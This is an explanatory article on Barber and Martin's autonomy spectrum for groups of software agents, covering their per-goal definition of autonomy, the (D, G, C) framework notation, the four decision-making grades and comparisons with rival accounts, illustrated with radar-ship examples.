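# Barber and Martin's decision-making autonomy spectrum for agent groups

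## Where the framework came from and the ideas it assumes

Barber and Martin's decision-making autonomy spectrum is a way to describe and change who decides what in a group of artificial agents. K. Suzanne Barber, Cheryl Martin and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin developed it between the mid-1990s and 2006. They graded an agent's independence separately for each goal, so one agent may take orders about one goal, decide jointly with others about another, and decide alone about a third. Agents can change these grades while they run. *Autonomy of Decision-Makers in Coalitions* (Barber and Martin, 2002) gives the simple example of a household thermostat, which keeps a room within a temperature range on its own, while somebody else picks the temperature. In Barber and Martin's view, people who argue over whether a thermostat is autonomous are arguing over which of those two goals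 matters more.

### Agents, goals and intentions

An agent, in this literature, is a program or machine that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions in response. That information may be noisy or incomplete, according to the University of Edinburgh's introduction to the field, *Multi-agent systems and data intelligence*. A multi-agent system is a set of agents that act in a shared environment to complete a task. People can count as agents too. In slides that share the title of the 2002 paper, Barber, Martin and Graser (2002) drew a network of decision-makers that included humans, software that assists humans and fully automated agents.

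A goal is a state of affairs that an agent works to bring about or maintain, and a subgoal is a smaller goal that serves a larger one. In *Adaptive decision-making frameworks for dynamic multi-agent organizational change* (2006), the main account of the framework, Martin and Barber use "making decisions" to mean creating subgoals, selecting among them and allocating them to agents. Suppose the radars on three ships interfere with one another, which is the problem the Austin group used for its tests. The goal is to end the interference, and "switch ship 2's radar to another frequency" is a subgoal. Whichever agent picks that subgoal and assigns it to ship 2 is deciding how the group pursues the goal. Deciding in this sense does not require consciousness or free will.

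"Intend" is also a technical term, which Martin and Barber take from work on commitment by philosophers and computer scientists, in particular a 1990 paper by Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque. Cohen and Levesque say that an agent intends a goal once it has chosen the goal and committed to achieving it. At least one agent must intend each goal in the framework, since otherwise no agent would work on it.

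The framework adds a rule that two agents never intend the same instance of a goal. Martin and Barber illustrate it with a robot that has to get through a maze and a second agent that can manipulate the maze. Both may intend "the robot travels through maze 42", but the framework records this as two goals with the same content, one belonging to each agent. The agents may or may not decide together how to achieve them. If their communication link breaks, they stop deciding together, but each still has its own goal and can pursue it in its own way.

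In earlier theories of joint intention, a group holds a goal collectively, and its members agree to work together at the same moment they commit to the goal. If they can no longer work together, the joint intention ends, and they cannot each go on pursuing it alone. Martin and Barber needed to separate the agreement from the commitment, because agents that keep changing who decides would otherwise lose their goals with every change.

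The framework separates taking on a goal from choosing how to make decisions about it, so it assumes that an agent may take on a goal for reasons unrelated to how those decisions will be made. Martin and Barber acknowledge the contrast with Cora Excelente-Toledo and Nicholas Jennings (2004), whose agents bid on a goal and a method of coordination together and can turn the goal down if they see no workable way to cooperate. Many people accept a job only if they get to run it, and the framework has no obvious place for that kind of bargain.

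### Organisational structure

Who decides is part of the larger question of how a group of agents is organised. Horling and Lesser (2005), in *A survey of multi-agent organizational paradigms*, define the organisation of a multi-agent system as the roles, relationships and authority structures that govern its behaviour. By this definition, every multi-agent system has an organisation, even if nobody wrote it down. Martin and Barber define an organisational structure as the pattern of information, control and communication relationships among the agents, together with the distribution of tasks, resources and capabilities. They define an organisation as that structure plus the identity of the agents who fill it.

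Barber and Martin's framework covers only part of an agent group's structure. It records which agents control the decisions about a goal, how much control each has, and which agents they can assign tasks to. It does not cover who knows what, who can talk to whom, or who owns which resources. In their experiments, they also gave all agents the same capabilities, resources and expertise. This isolates the effect of who decides, but it sets aside which agents should work together, a question they leave to research on coalition formation.

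### Fixed arrangements and changing conditions

Designers of multi-agent systems had traditionally settled the organisation before the system ran, often without making the choice explicit. If the programmer writes one agent to send assignments and the others to wait for them, for example, the programmer has already settled who decides. This works as long as the designer can foresee the problems the agents will face. *Supporting Dynamic Adaptive Autonomy for Agent-based Systems*, a 1996 workshop paper on manufacturing, accepts a fixed organisation for "well-defined contexts" but argues that in changing ones the right arrangement may depend on the situation.

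Martin and Barber consider three kinds of problem. An agent may fail, and the others then need to remove it from their joint decision-making. Communication may fail, and agents that can't eventually take the initiative will then wait for orders that never arrive. Agents may also perform badly together even when nothing has failed, and a new collaboration might then do better.

Martin and Barber took the general principle behind this from contingency theory, a theory of human organisations which holds that the best way to organise depends on the conditions an organisation faces. They credit its first formal statement to Lawrence and Lorsch (1967), whose *Organization and environment* drew on cases from the American chemical, food and packaging industries. The idea is somewhat older. The Talking About Organizations podcast's guide, *Rack BC — Contingency Theory*, traces it to the management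 writer Mary Parker Follett and presents it as a challenge to Taylorism, the "scientific management" school that looked for the one best way to do any job.

Martin and Barber give the theory as three claims:

1. There is no one best way to organise.
2. Not all ways of organising are equally effective.
3. Which way is best depends on environmental conditions.

The argument needs the second claim because, if every structure did equally well, there would be no single best one but also no reason to change structures.

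The theory began as an account of how an organisation should fit its environment. Later work added that, to stay effective, an organisation may have to change when conditions do. The Austin group's early arguments for applying this to software were rather quick. *Sensible Agents* (Barber, Goel and colleagues, 2000) offered human management theory and practice as "proof" that no single structure will always suit a group of agents, on the ground that corporations often reorganise. But this is an analogy, and a company may reorganise over months, with managers who can argue about it, while software agents would have to do so in the middle of a task.

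Better support comes from work on software agents themselves. In *An Organizational Self-Design Model for Organizational Change*, So and Durfee (1993) calculated how long different groups of agents take to add up a list of numbers. If handling each number takes one unit of time, a single agent needs 16 units to add sixteen numbers. Fifteen agents can instead be arranged in a tree, where each agent splits its list in half and passes the halves down, the bottom eight agents add two numbers each, and the partial sums travel back up. Their formulas give 11 units for the tree if a message takes half a unit to deliver, but 23 units for the same task if a message takes two units, which is slower than a single agent.

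So and Durfee's example concerns the division of work, and Martin and Barber collect similar results on the division of decisions. Central control does well when agents share many resources, and decentralised control does well when they share few. Centralised groups are faster and more accurate on simple tasks, while distributed groups are faster and more accurate on complex ones. Decentralised decision-making responds better to uncertainty, but the agents have to spend time negotiating, which a central decision-maker avoids. In 2005 Horling and Lesser described it as generally agreed that no single type of organisation suits all situations.

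Contingency theory alone does not justify switching arrangements during a run. Even if each situation has its own best arrangement, switching may be a bad idea, because agents that change who decides have to abandon half-finished solutions and start over. Martin and Barber therefore hypothesized separately that the best arrangement differs from situation to situation, and that agents who switch arrangements as the situation changes can do significantly better than agents who keep one throughout. The case for letting agents change their own grades rests on the second hypothesis.

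### Replacing the players or changing the structure

Other researchers were also building agents that reorganise themselves, and Martin and Barber sort this work into two kinds. Reconfiguration puts different agents into the same structure, while restructuring changes the structure itself. A football team reconfigures when it replaces an injured captain, and would restructure if the players abolished the captaincy and voted on tactics instead.

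Their main example of reconfiguration is STEAM, a model of teamwork that Milind Tambe presented in *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997). He tested it on, among other things, simulated companies of attack helicopters, whose members take roles such as scout or commander and monitor whether their teammates can still perform theirs. If the scout crashes into a hill before it has surveyed its area, another part of the team can take over the scouting. If no repair is possible, the company recognises the failure and flies home instead of waiting indefinitely. Similarly, in RETSINA, another system of the period, "middle agents" help to replace an agent that supplies information when it disappears.

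Both systems recover from the loss of an agent. Neither checks whether the role was sensible to begin with, or whether the scout should take orders from the commander at all. Martin and Barber, following So and Durfee, see this as the limit of reconfiguration, which tries to maintain the designer's structure on the assumption that it is appropriate.

Restructuring had its own precedents. Toru Ishida, Les Gasser and Makoto Yokoo (1992) built a system in which an overloaded agent splits into two and two idle agents merge into one. This balances the load well but, as Martin and Barber point out, does not generalise, since two helicopter pilots, for example, cannot be merged. Martin and Barber wanted a more general method and concluded that agents would need an explicit description of their own organisation that they could read and rewrite. Their framework provides this description for one aspect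 of the organisation, the control of decisions, and so counts as restructuring.

Reorganisation can be hard to distinguish from dynamic coordination, in which agents change how they schedule their actions or which of them handles which task. In one air-defence simulation that Martin and Barber cite, every unit always decides for itself, and what varies is which incoming warhead each one shoots down. They concede that reorganisation and dynamic coordination can have very similar effects, so an observer who sees only the agents' behaviour will find it hard to tell which is happening. This affects their claim that their approach is the first to let agents manipulate the distribution of decision-making control dynamically and explicitly at run time. Other agents may well have changed who was in charge, so the claim depends largely on the word "explicitly", which refers to the way the Austin agents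 made the change by altering a record of who was in charge.

### From Sensible Agents to the 2006 article

The framework grew out of the Sensible Agents project at Barber's laboratory in Austin. In *Sensible agents* (1997), Barber, Goel and colleagues described agents that adapt their behaviour to their own goals and those of the whole system. Each agent had five modules, two of which held its models of itself and of other agents. The version demonstrated in 2000 had four modules: an Action Planner, which makes plans and coordinates them with other agents; a Perspective Modeler, which assesses the situation and the reliability of incoming information; a Conflict Resolution Advisor, which identifies conflicts and suggests ways to resolve them; and an Autonomy Reasoner, which chooses who will decide about each goal. Only the Action Planner contains knowledge specific to the application. The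 other modules are meant to work unchanged on problems other than radar.

The researchers first called the ability to change grades Dynamic Adaptive Autonomy (DAA). Barber (1999), in *Dynamic adaptive autonomy in agent-based systems*, argued that a designer cannot settle the best arrangement for a group in advance, because it depends partly on factors that can change during operation. Two journal articles on DAA followed. The first was Barber, Goel and Martin's *Dynamic adaptive autonomy in multi-agent systems* (2000). The second, Barber and Martin's *Dynamic adaptive autonomy in multiagent systems: Representation and justification* (2001), identified control over decisions as the key dimension of an agent's autonomy and reported experiments in which adaptive agents outperformed agents with fixed autonomy.

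That second article appeared in May 2001, the same month as Martin's doctoral dissertation, *Adaptive decision-making frameworks for multi-agent systems*. The dissertation's title uses the new name for the same capability, Adaptive Decision-Making Frameworks (ADMF), as do the 2002 papers and the long 2006 article. The new name arguably fits better, because "autonomy" sounds like a property that an agent has by itself, while a decision-making framework is an arrangement among agents, and each agent's grade follows from its place in it.

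The term for the grades also changed. In the early papers it was an agent's "autonomy level" for a goal, and in the 2006 article it was the agent's "decision-making interaction style". "Grade" covers both and avoids confusion with the levels that designers, assessors and regulators assign to whole AI systems.

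## What is graded: control over how a goal is pursued

A grade measures how much control an agent has over decisions about how to pursue a particular goal. This is narrower than the ordinary idea of autonomy. Barber and Martin start from the usage common among their colleagues and change it wherever it doesn't suit a group of agents.

### Building the definition

Many researchers in the 1990s understood an agent's autonomy as freedom from human intervention, oversight or control. That definition suits a single program working for a single user. In a large group of agents, though, the user may be far removed from what any one agent does, and an agent that only follows another program's orders would count as autonomous because the orders don't come from a human. So Barber and Martin widen the definition to freedom from control by any other agent, human or artificial.

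Freedom from orders does not by itself make something autonomous, since a stone has it too. Barber and Martin add two properties that researchers commonly expect of autonomous agents. An autonomous agent has goals, and it is free or unfree with respect to those goals. It is also proactive, meaning that it considers its goals, decides how to achieve them and acts on its decisions.

At this stage, an autonomous agent is one that actively pursues its goals without any other agent interfering with it, overseeing it or controlling it. No agent could literally meet this condition, because other agents always affect it somehow. Barber and Martin therefore rule out only intervention in the decisions about how the agent should pursue its goals. They can then drop "oversight" and "control" from the definition, arguing that anyone acting on their oversight would have to intervene in those decisions.

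So far, an agent either is autonomous or isn't. Barber and Martin find it more useful to allow degrees, so that they can distinguish weak intervention from strong. They also assess autonomy separately for each goal. In their final definition, an agent's degree of autonomy with respect to a goal it is actively pursuing is the degree to which the process of deciding how to pursue that goal "is free from intervention by any other agent".

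Barber and Martin replace their all-or-nothing definition of autonomy a few lines after giving it. Every later version is social, because it makes an agent's autonomy depend on what other agents do. *Autonomy Reconsidered*, by Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, quotes the all-or-nothing version and groups it with definitions that reject a social notion of autonomy and stress independence from human input, which seems to be a misreading.

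### Three ways to intervene

To justify counting only one kind of interference, Barber and Martin divide the ways other agents can affect an agent into three categories, which they adapted from Castelfranchi's *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995). The radar ships from the Austin experiments can illustrate them. Each ship's agent controls the frequency of one radar, and radars interfere when they are close together and use similar frequencies.

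- Ship 1 can change ship 2's environment. If it moves its own radar to a new frequency, the interference on ship 2 gets better or worse.
- Ship 1 can influence ship 2's beliefs, for example by reporting that a certain frequency is free.
- Ship 1 can determine ship 2's goals or tasks by assigning it the task of switching to a certain frequency.

In their slides, Barber and Martin name the corresponding freedoms environmental isolation, incredulity and self-determination.

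Many interventions belong to more than one type. An order changes the environment because it travels as a signal, and ship 2 must believe that ship 1 wants it to switch before it can obey. Barber and Martin suggest that designers classify each interaction by its main effect, which for an order is the change in the receiver's goals. They concede that it can be difficult to trace a change inside an agent to one intervention, especially if nobody knows how the agent works internally, and they leave the procedure for classifying interactions to future work. Suppose ship 1 reports that a frequency is free and adds that it would be helpful if ship 2 moved there. If ship 2 moves, it isn't obvious whether ship 1 has influenced a belief or assigned a task.

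Martin and Barber hold that only the assignment of goals and tasks directly affects an agent's autonomy, and that changes to the environment do not affect it at all. The claim about the environment is plausible, since every agent in a shared world has to cope with what the others do and still chooses its own response. The argument about orders rests on authority. A coalition leader, a military commander or an employer can assign a task without convincing the subordinate that it is worth doing, so the subordinate's own view of how to pursue the larger goal plays no part. Information, by contrast, leaves the receiver to decide what to do about it.

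### Steering an agent through its beliefs

Controlling what an agent knows can be an effective way to control what it does. Suppose ship 2 decides alone which frequency to use but relies on ship 1 to tell it which frequencies the other ships occupy. Ship 1 wants ship 2 on a particular frequency, so it reports that all the others are taken, and ship 2 picks the only one left. Ship 2 is locally autonomous here and would have been command-driven if ship 1 had given it an order, but ship 1 chooses the outcome either way. If several frequencies are free, ship 1 can do the same without lying by mentioning only the one it prefers.

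Martin and Barber reply that an agent always has to interpret incoming information before it can change the agent's beliefs. This interpretation gives the agent a basic freedom no matter how open it is to information from others, so influence over its beliefs affects its autonomy only indirectly. An agent that can accept new goals through task assignments has no such freedom from the agents that assign them.

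This is partly right, since ship 2 could check the report with its own receiver, or decide from past experience that ship 1 is unreliable. And if all influence on beliefs reduced autonomy, every useful message would reduce it. Philosophers make a similar allowance for people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy*, nobody can govern themselves without being subject to influences they did not authorise, and only some of those influences undermine self-government.

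Castelfranchi's principle of the "non negotiability of beliefs" may be better support for treating beliefs and goals differently. Promising somebody a reward or threatening them can get them to take on a task, but it can't change what they believe. If so, an agent with power over another can influence the other's goals directly, but can influence its beliefs only through evidence, or apparent evidence.

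The reply about interpretation still fails to show that agents are free from influence over their beliefs. A program that copies every incoming message into its database also "interprets" the messages, in the sense that it has to read them, but reading them does not protect it from influence. Orders need interpretation too. On Barber and Martin's own account, an agent that receives an order first forms the belief that the sender wants the task done. If having to interpret messages frees an agent from influence over its beliefs, it should equally free the agent from orders.

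In the framework, orders differ from information because a command-driven agent has agreed in advance to accept assignments and is penalised for refusing one, whereas no agent has to commit to believing reports. But a designer could build an agent that accepts whatever a certain source reports. The agent would then be bound by that source's reports as a command-driven agent is bound by orders, yet its grade would not change. Barber and Martin's defence therefore works only for agents that can check what they hear or turn to other sources. The Stanford article distinguishes influences by whether they undermine a person's authority over their own actions, while the Austin definition treats all influence on beliefs as harmless.

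Barber and Park (2004), in *Agent belief autonomy in open multi-agent systems*, later state that an agent must control its beliefs as well as its tasks and goals to be autonomous. For each goal, they assess an agent's belief autonomy by how much it depends on others to form its beliefs about itself, the other agents and the environment. They propose that an agent choose its sources by how reliable they are, how much of the needed information they cover and how promptly they deliver it. Because each agent knows only a limited number of sources, agents also have to share what they know about other sources.

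On this account, ship 2 has full control over its decision but very little belief autonomy, which describes its position much better than the grade alone. The second measure doesn't prevent steering, because a source with an excellent record can still mislead an agent on the one occasion when it matters. It also didn't replace the original definition, which Martin and Barber restated two years later with the claim that influence on beliefs has only an indirect effect.

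### The thermostat

A thermostat is a simple example of grading autonomy by goal. When set to 20 degrees, it has the goal of keeping the room near that temperature. It chooses between two subgoals, turning a heater on and turning it off, and no other agent takes part in the choice. It is therefore fully autonomous about maintaining the temperature but, as Barber and Martin say, not about determining its set point.

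This second judgment doesn't quite follow from their definition, which assigns a degree of autonomy only for goals that an agent is actively pursuing. A thermostat doesn't try to choose a set point, so strictly speaking its degree of autonomy about that goal is undefined rather than zero.

The example works better with a larger goal, such as keeping the household comfortable. Suppose the thermostat can be said to pursue this goal. The householder alone decides to achieve it by keeping the room at 20 degrees, and assigns that subgoal to the thermostat. The thermostat is then command-driven about comfort and locally autonomous about the temperature, which is an ordinary division of labour.

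The grade doesn't measure how well the thermostat works. Goodrich and colleagues give their own example of a thermostat, which must cool a room to a desired temperature within 20 minutes using only an air conditioner. The room can start anywhere between −30 and 30 degrees. They define "fulfillment" as the share of possible temperature courses under the thermostat's control that reach the goal in time. If the air conditioner is powerful enough, every course succeeds and fulfillment is one. They conclude that the thermostat is autonomous in that it needs no human input, but not in the sense of being able to do many interesting things.

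If the air conditioner is replaced with a weak one, the ratio falls, because the room no longer cools in time on hot days and the thermostat could benefit from help. The thermostat's grade stays the same, since it still decides alone. The Austin definition requires an agent to use its capabilities but doesn't require them to be sufficient, so a thermostat and a sophisticated route planner can have the same grade for their respective goals.

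### What counts as one goal

The thermostat's grade depended on which goal we asked about, and the same is generally true of other agents. Someone has to decide where one goal ends and another begins, and different choices can give different grades to agents that behave identically.

Splitting a goal can change how each agent's control is graded. Suppose that whenever two ships' radars interfere, ship 1 picks the new frequencies and ship 2 picks when to switch. If "end the interference" is one goal, the ships seem to share control over how to pursue it. If "choose the frequencies" and "choose when to switch" are separate goals, each ship decides alone about one and takes orders about the other.

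Merging goals can have the opposite effect. Suppose three ships each choose a frequency without consulting anyone. Each is locally autonomous about keeping its own radar clear, but an admiral might describe the same events as the fleet pursuing one goal, "keep all three radars clear", with three agents contributing to the decisions. The framework partly guards against this redescription, because every goal in it needs an agent that intends it, and none of the ships intends the fleet's goal. The ships can still choose to combine their goals. Martin and Barber let a set of goals share one decision-making framework, and the decisions must then satisfy all of them at once.

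An agent's grade depends on which goal is being graded. When ship 1 orders ship 2 to change frequency, ship 2 is command-driven about ending the interference. But the order also gives ship 2 a new goal, "change frequency", and if ship 1 left the details open, ship 2 decides alone how to pursue it. A subordinate almost always has some discretion about how to carry out an order, so an agent that is command-driven about one goal will often be locally autonomous about the goal the order creates. The two grades don't contradict each other because they apply to different goals.

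None of this causes much trouble inside the Austin system. Each agent there keeps an explicit list of its own goals and its beliefs about other agents' goals, and attaches decision-making frameworks to the items on the list. Each item counts as one goal. A goal can have only one framework at a time, but this rule applies to items on the list. If two items describe nearly the same outcome in different words, each can have its own framework, and agents that check for conflicts would find none.

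An observer grading somebody else's software, or a human organisation, may have no such list and have to write one. The definition does not stop the observer from choosing a list that produces the grades they hoped for, so a grade means little unless it comes with the goal, described in enough detail for another person to check who decides what.

### Where the goal came from

The definition concerns how an agent pursues a goal, regardless of how it got the goal. An agent that receives all its goals from a human still gets a high grade for each one if it alone decides how to achieve it.

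Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe think this leaves out the essential part of autonomy. In *Autonomy*, they distinguish independence in achieving goals, with Barber and Martin's work as an example, from the ability to generate one's own goals, which is the conception they prefer. In their theory, goals arise from motivations, which are more basic and don't derive from anything else. Greed, for instance, is a motivation that may produce the goal of robbing a bank. An agent either can generate goals in this way or can't, so autonomy has no degrees, and an agent that needs help to rob the bank is no less autonomous. They do grant that independence is a useful approximation in practice, partly because designers can measure and adjust its degree.

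Barber and Martin's definition partly accounts for where a goal comes from. They describe determining goals and tasks as deciding which subgoals an agent should perform to carry out a higher-level goal or its "inherent purpose". If another agent hands over a goal that serves one of the receiver's higher goals, this counts as intervention in how the receiver pursues the higher goal, as in the example of the thermostat and comfort. The origin of a goal can therefore affect a grade, as long as there is a higher goal to grade. If a designer gives an agent its most basic purpose, there is no higher goal for which the agent could be command-driven, so the grade cannot reflect that somebody else chose the purpose.

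The spectrum doesn't cover giving up a goal either. *Situated Autonomy*, a conference paper from 2000, also relates autonomy to an agent, a situation and a goal, but it includes abandoning the goal among the agent's choices. In the Austin framework, that choice is separate from who decides how to pursue the goal.

### Huber's alternative: layers of separation

In *Considerations for Flexible Autonomy within BDI Intelligent Agent Architectures* (1999), Huber proposed a measure that covers much of what the Austin definition leaves out. BDI stands for belief, desire and intention, the three kinds of internal state that programmers use to build such agents. Desires are the agent's goals, and an intention is a commitment to a particular plan for achieving one. Huber adds capabilities, chiefly the library of plans available to the agent.

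Huber objected to definitions that would count an agent as autonomous even if an outside force completely dominated its goals or motivations. Huber was criticizing other researchers, including Luck and d'Inverno, but the objection also applies to a locally autonomous agent whose goals all come from someone else. Castelfranchi had already proposed a "double filter" against influence, to give an agent control over its beliefs and goals. Huber extends this idea to intentions and capabilities, and counts the layers between the outside world and each of these four parts of the agent. A layer is either a step of reasoning where the agent could reject what it has received, or an intermediate form the information takes on its way in. A score of zero would mean that outsiders have direct access, while an infinite score would mean that nothing outside could ever influence the agent, which Huber thinks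 would probably make it "completely sociopathic".

Huber worked out the scores for JAM, an existing agent architecture. A new intention normally passes through five layers. The agent:

1. generates candidate intentions from its beliefs, goals and plans;
2. holds them in a list;
3. selects the one with the highest utility;
4. holds that one separately;
5. adds it to its current intentions.

An influence can take a shorter route through the Observer, an optional procedure that runs on every cycle. The Observer can add an intention straight from the list of candidates, so this route has three layers. Huber scores JAM at three for intentions because an influence could always take the shortest route. The Observer can also change beliefs, goals and the plan library in a single step, so JAM scores one for each of these.

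The four scores would expose an agent that believes everything it hears, which the Austin grade misses. They would also expose an agent that accepts plans from strangers. Huber describes a hostile plan that gets into an agent's library. The agent may not run it, because the plan has to match a goal or conclusion the agent already has. If the plan does run, it can make the agent do anything, including submit to another agent. In the Austin scheme, an agent that picked this plan from its own library without consulting anyone would be locally autonomous up to that moment.

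But Huber's scores apply to the whole architecture, not to particular goals. A JAM agent that takes orders about one goal and gives orders about another has the same four scores for both, so the scores don't show who is in charge of which goal. The count also doesn't measure how well each layer works. An agent could have nine layers of reasoning and accept every request at each one. Huber admits that adding layers eventually becomes "gratuitous", raising the score without any benefit.

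The two approaches also need different evidence. Carabelea, Boissier and Florea (2004), in *Autonomy in Multi-agent Systems*, distinguish external from internal perspectives on autonomy. Huber's measure is clearly internal, since counting the layers requires seeing the agent's design. The Austin grade is closer to external, because it depends on an arrangement among agents. It isn't purely external, since sorting interventions into types may require knowing how the agents work inside, as Barber and Martin admit.

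This makes a large practical difference for agents that are supposed to change their autonomy while they run. In the Austin system, the agents agree on a new record of who decides and who must carry out the decisions, then act on it. A JAM agent would have to add or remove parts of its own reasoning. Switching off the Observer is the quickest way to raise its low scores, from one to at least three. Huber warns that this needs great care because the Observer usually does work the agent can't go without for long, and says it is unclear when an architecture should make such changes by itself.

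## The four grades and how they are written down

Martin and Barber write each decision-making framework as three sets, (D, G, C). D contains the agents who make the decisions. G, the focus, contains the goal or goals they decide how to achieve. C, the authority-over list, contains the agents who must carry out the decisions. The agents in D break the goals in G into subgoals, which they assign to agents in C.

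D and G come directly from the definition of autonomy, which concerns how far other agents intervene in decisions about a particular goal, so any record of autonomy has to name the deciders and the goal. C is included because deciding how to pursue a goal largely means handing out subgoals, which achieves nothing if no agent has agreed to accept them. Martin and Barber therefore require at least one agent to commit in advance to accepting assignments. The decision-makers don't have to give work to everyone in C. Presumably they can also ask an agent outside C for help, but that agent has made no commitment and can refuse.

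### The rules on D, G and C

A framework has to satisfy a few rules:

- Some agent must intend each goal in G. The notation labels each goal with the agent that intends it, but the agents in D may decide about other agents' goals as well as their own.
- D and C must each have at least one member. The same agent can be in both.
- A goal can have only one framework at a time.
- A framework can cover several goals, in which case the decisions must satisfy all of them at once.
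- An agent can take part in any number of frameworks, from none up to one for every goal in the system.

Martin and Barber say two frameworks conflict if they apply to the same goal, and only one can then be in force. Otherwise it would be unclear how agents should make decisions about that goal. For example, if ship 1 had the authority to choose ship 2's radar frequency while ship 2 had sole authority over it, they could pick different frequencies and both act within their authority.

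This meaning of conflict is narrower than the everyday one. Suppose ship 1 orders ship 2 to use a certain frequency from noon, and ship 2, which decides alone about its own repairs, plans to switch its radar off at noon. The plans are incompatible, but the two frameworks don't conflict because they cover different goals. The agents have to detect the problem another way, and in the Sensible Agents system they used the Conflict Resolution Advisor.

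Each agent keeps its own records of the frameworks it takes part in and is responsible for recording only one per goal. No central register enforces this rule. The records can be incomplete, since an agent in C may not know who else is in C. They can also disagree. If ship 2 misses a message, ship 1's records may list ship 1 as deciding ship 2's frequency, while ship 2's records list ship 2. Each ship obeys the rule in its own records, but the goal now has two frameworks. The agents try to prevent this by following a set procedure for agreeing on any shared framework.

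### How this differs from joint intention

The rule that each goal belongs to one agent departs from earlier theories of teamwork. Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, contrast ordinary traffic with a convoy. Drivers in traffic act at the same time, and signs and rules coordinate them, but nobody would call this teamwork. Drivers who decide to travel as a convoy seem to act more like a single agent, with beliefs, goals and intentions beyond those of the individual drivers. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, hold that team members must be aware of, and care about, how the group's effort as a whole is going.

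In such theories, neither the goal nor the agreement to work together can outlast the other, whereas the Austin notation records them separately. Suppose three drivers are going to the coast in a convoy and deciding on the route together. Each has its own goal of reaching the coast, and one framework covers all three goals, with all three drivers in both D and C. If driver 3 gets lost and cannot call the others, that framework ends. Drivers 1 and 2 can set up a new one for their two goals, and driver 3 can decide alone how to pursue its own. Nobody needs a new goal, because only the record of who decides has changed.

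A defender of joint intentions could reply that driver 3 still wants to reach the coast and can form an individual intention to do so. Levesque and colleagues examine how joint commitments relate to members' individual commitments. The only advantage of the Austin notation may therefore be that it records the individual goal from the start, so agents don't have to reconstruct it whenever a group breaks up. This advantage is modest for a convoy but larger for software agents that may regroup many times in one run.

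The separation also has drawbacks. If driver 1 learns that the coast road is closed and turns back without telling anyone, driver 1 has failed the team by Levesque and colleagues' standard. Members of a framework have to take part in decisions and accept assignments, but (D, G, C) has no way to express a duty to keep each other informed.

Some goals also make sense only for a group. If the drivers want to travel as a convoy, each has to intend this separately, and driver 3 still has the goal after losing the other two. The end of a framework doesn't end the goals it covered, so driver 3 would need some other reason to drop this one.

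### The conditions for each grade

Martin and Barber define the grades by conditions on the three sets. They write the conditions for one agent, a₀, the agent working out its own grade. Vertical bars mean the number of members in a set, ∈ means "is a member of" and ∉ means "is not a member of".

- Command-driven: a₀ ∉ D and a₀ ∈ C. The agent doesn't decide, and has to carry out what others decide.
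- True consensus: |D| > 1 and a₀ ∈ D; all the decision-makers have equal power; |D| = |C|, and every agent in D is also in C. The agent decides with at least one other on equal terms, and the agents who decide are exactly the agents who must carry out the decisions.
- Locally autonomous: |D| = 1 and a₀ ∈ D; |G| = 1 and the goal in G is one of a₀'s own; |C| = 1 and a₀ ∈ C. The agent decides alone about one goal of its own, and only it has to carry out the decisions.
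- Master: |D| = 1 and a₀ ∈ D; C contains at least one agent other than a₀. The agent decides alone, and some other agent has to carry out the decisions.

The conditions on C for true consensus amount to D = C, because two sets of the same size are identical if one contains the other. The condition of equal power always holds in the 2006 article because its notation cannot record that one decision-maker has more say than another. An earlier, fuller version can record this.

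Only the locally autonomous condition includes G. A master can therefore decide about its own goals, other agents' goals or both, and a command-driven agent may be working towards a goal that only its master has. The master may or may not be in C, and it has the same grade whether it assigns all the work to others or does most of it itself.

To work out its grade, a command-driven agent only has to check whether it is in D and whether it is in C, so its copy of the framework can leave out some of the other agents in C. An agent in a consensus needs a complete copy because it has to compare the two sets. If ship 1's copy omits ship 2 from C, ship 1 will conclude that it isn't in a true consensus.

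### One place on the spectrum, two names

The four grades occupy only three places on the spectrum. In their 2002 slides, Barber and Martin draw a line from 0 to 1, with command-driven at 0, true consensus in the middle, and both locally autonomous and master at 1. The 2000 demonstration paper by Barber and colleagues also puts locally autonomous and master in one entry, for an agent that plans alone and "may or may not give orders" to others.

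Locally autonomous and master share a place on the spectrum because autonomy in this framework means freedom from intervention in one's own decisions, and in both cases one agent decides alone. A ship that chooses only its own frequency is therefore just as autonomous as one that chooses frequencies for the whole fleet, although the second ship's decisions also bind the other ships.

The four names therefore combine the agent's share of control over the decision, which depends on D, with the reach of the decision-makers' authority, which depends on C. The line from 0 to 1 shows only the agent's share of control.

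This matters when agents change grades. Suppose ships 2 and 3 are both locally autonomous, and ship 3 then becomes ship 2's master. Ship 2 drops from 1 to 0 on the line, but ship 3 stays where it was, so someone following only ship 3's autonomy would miss the change. Ship 3's label does change to "master", but that label describes its power over another agent rather than its own freedom.

### An example with three ships

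Suppose three ships each have one goal, which is to manage the frequency of their own radar so as to reduce interference. Call these goals g₁, g₂ and g₃. Ship 1 decides for itself and ship 2, and ship 3 works alone. This requires two frameworks:

- D = {ship 1}, G = {g₁, g₂}, C = {ship 1, ship 2}
- D = {ship 3}, G = {g₃}, C = {ship 3}

Ship 1 is the only member of D in its framework and ship 2 is in C, so ship 1 is a master and ship 2 is command-driven. Ship 1 is also in C because it may have to change its own frequency. Ship 3 is the only decision-maker in its framework and the only agent that has to act, and the framework's single goal is its own, so it is locally autonomous. No goal appears in more than one framework, so the frameworks don't conflict.

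Since g₁ and g₂ share a framework, ship 1 has to find frequencies that suit both goals at once, instead of dealing with its own radar first. If communication between the two ships fails, they can replace their framework with ({ship 1}, {g₁}, {ship 1}) and ({ship 2}, {g₂}, {ship 2}). All three ships are then locally autonomous.

Martin and Barber call the set of all frameworks in force at one time the global DMF. A global DMF has to account for every goal in the system and can't contain conflicting frameworks. If no framework is in force for some goal, the global DMF includes a "NULL" framework for it, with D and C both empty. The global DMF can therefore record a goal and the agent that intends it even though no agent has taken charge of deciding how to pursue it.

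Barber and Martin name three global DMFs that work for any number of agents with one goal each. In "All LA", every agent is locally autonomous, so there are as many frameworks as agents. In "All CN", a single framework covers every goal, and every agent is in both D and C. "All M/CD" also has a single framework covering every goal, but one agent is the master and the rest are command-driven. For three agents, they add two mixtures, the one written out above and another in which two agents form a consensus while the third works alone.

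These five are a tiny part of what the notation allows. Three agents can fill D and C in seven ways each without leaving either empty, which gives 49 combinations per framework. One framework can cover all three goals (49), two frameworks can divide the goals in three ways (3 × 49²), or each goal can have its own (49³). The total is 124,901, not counting NULL frameworks. Most of these would be pointless, and many differ only in which agent plays which part. Martin and Barber say they picked the five to cover the "interesting" cases, and leave designers to choose a suitable set for their systems.

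### One agent with all four grades

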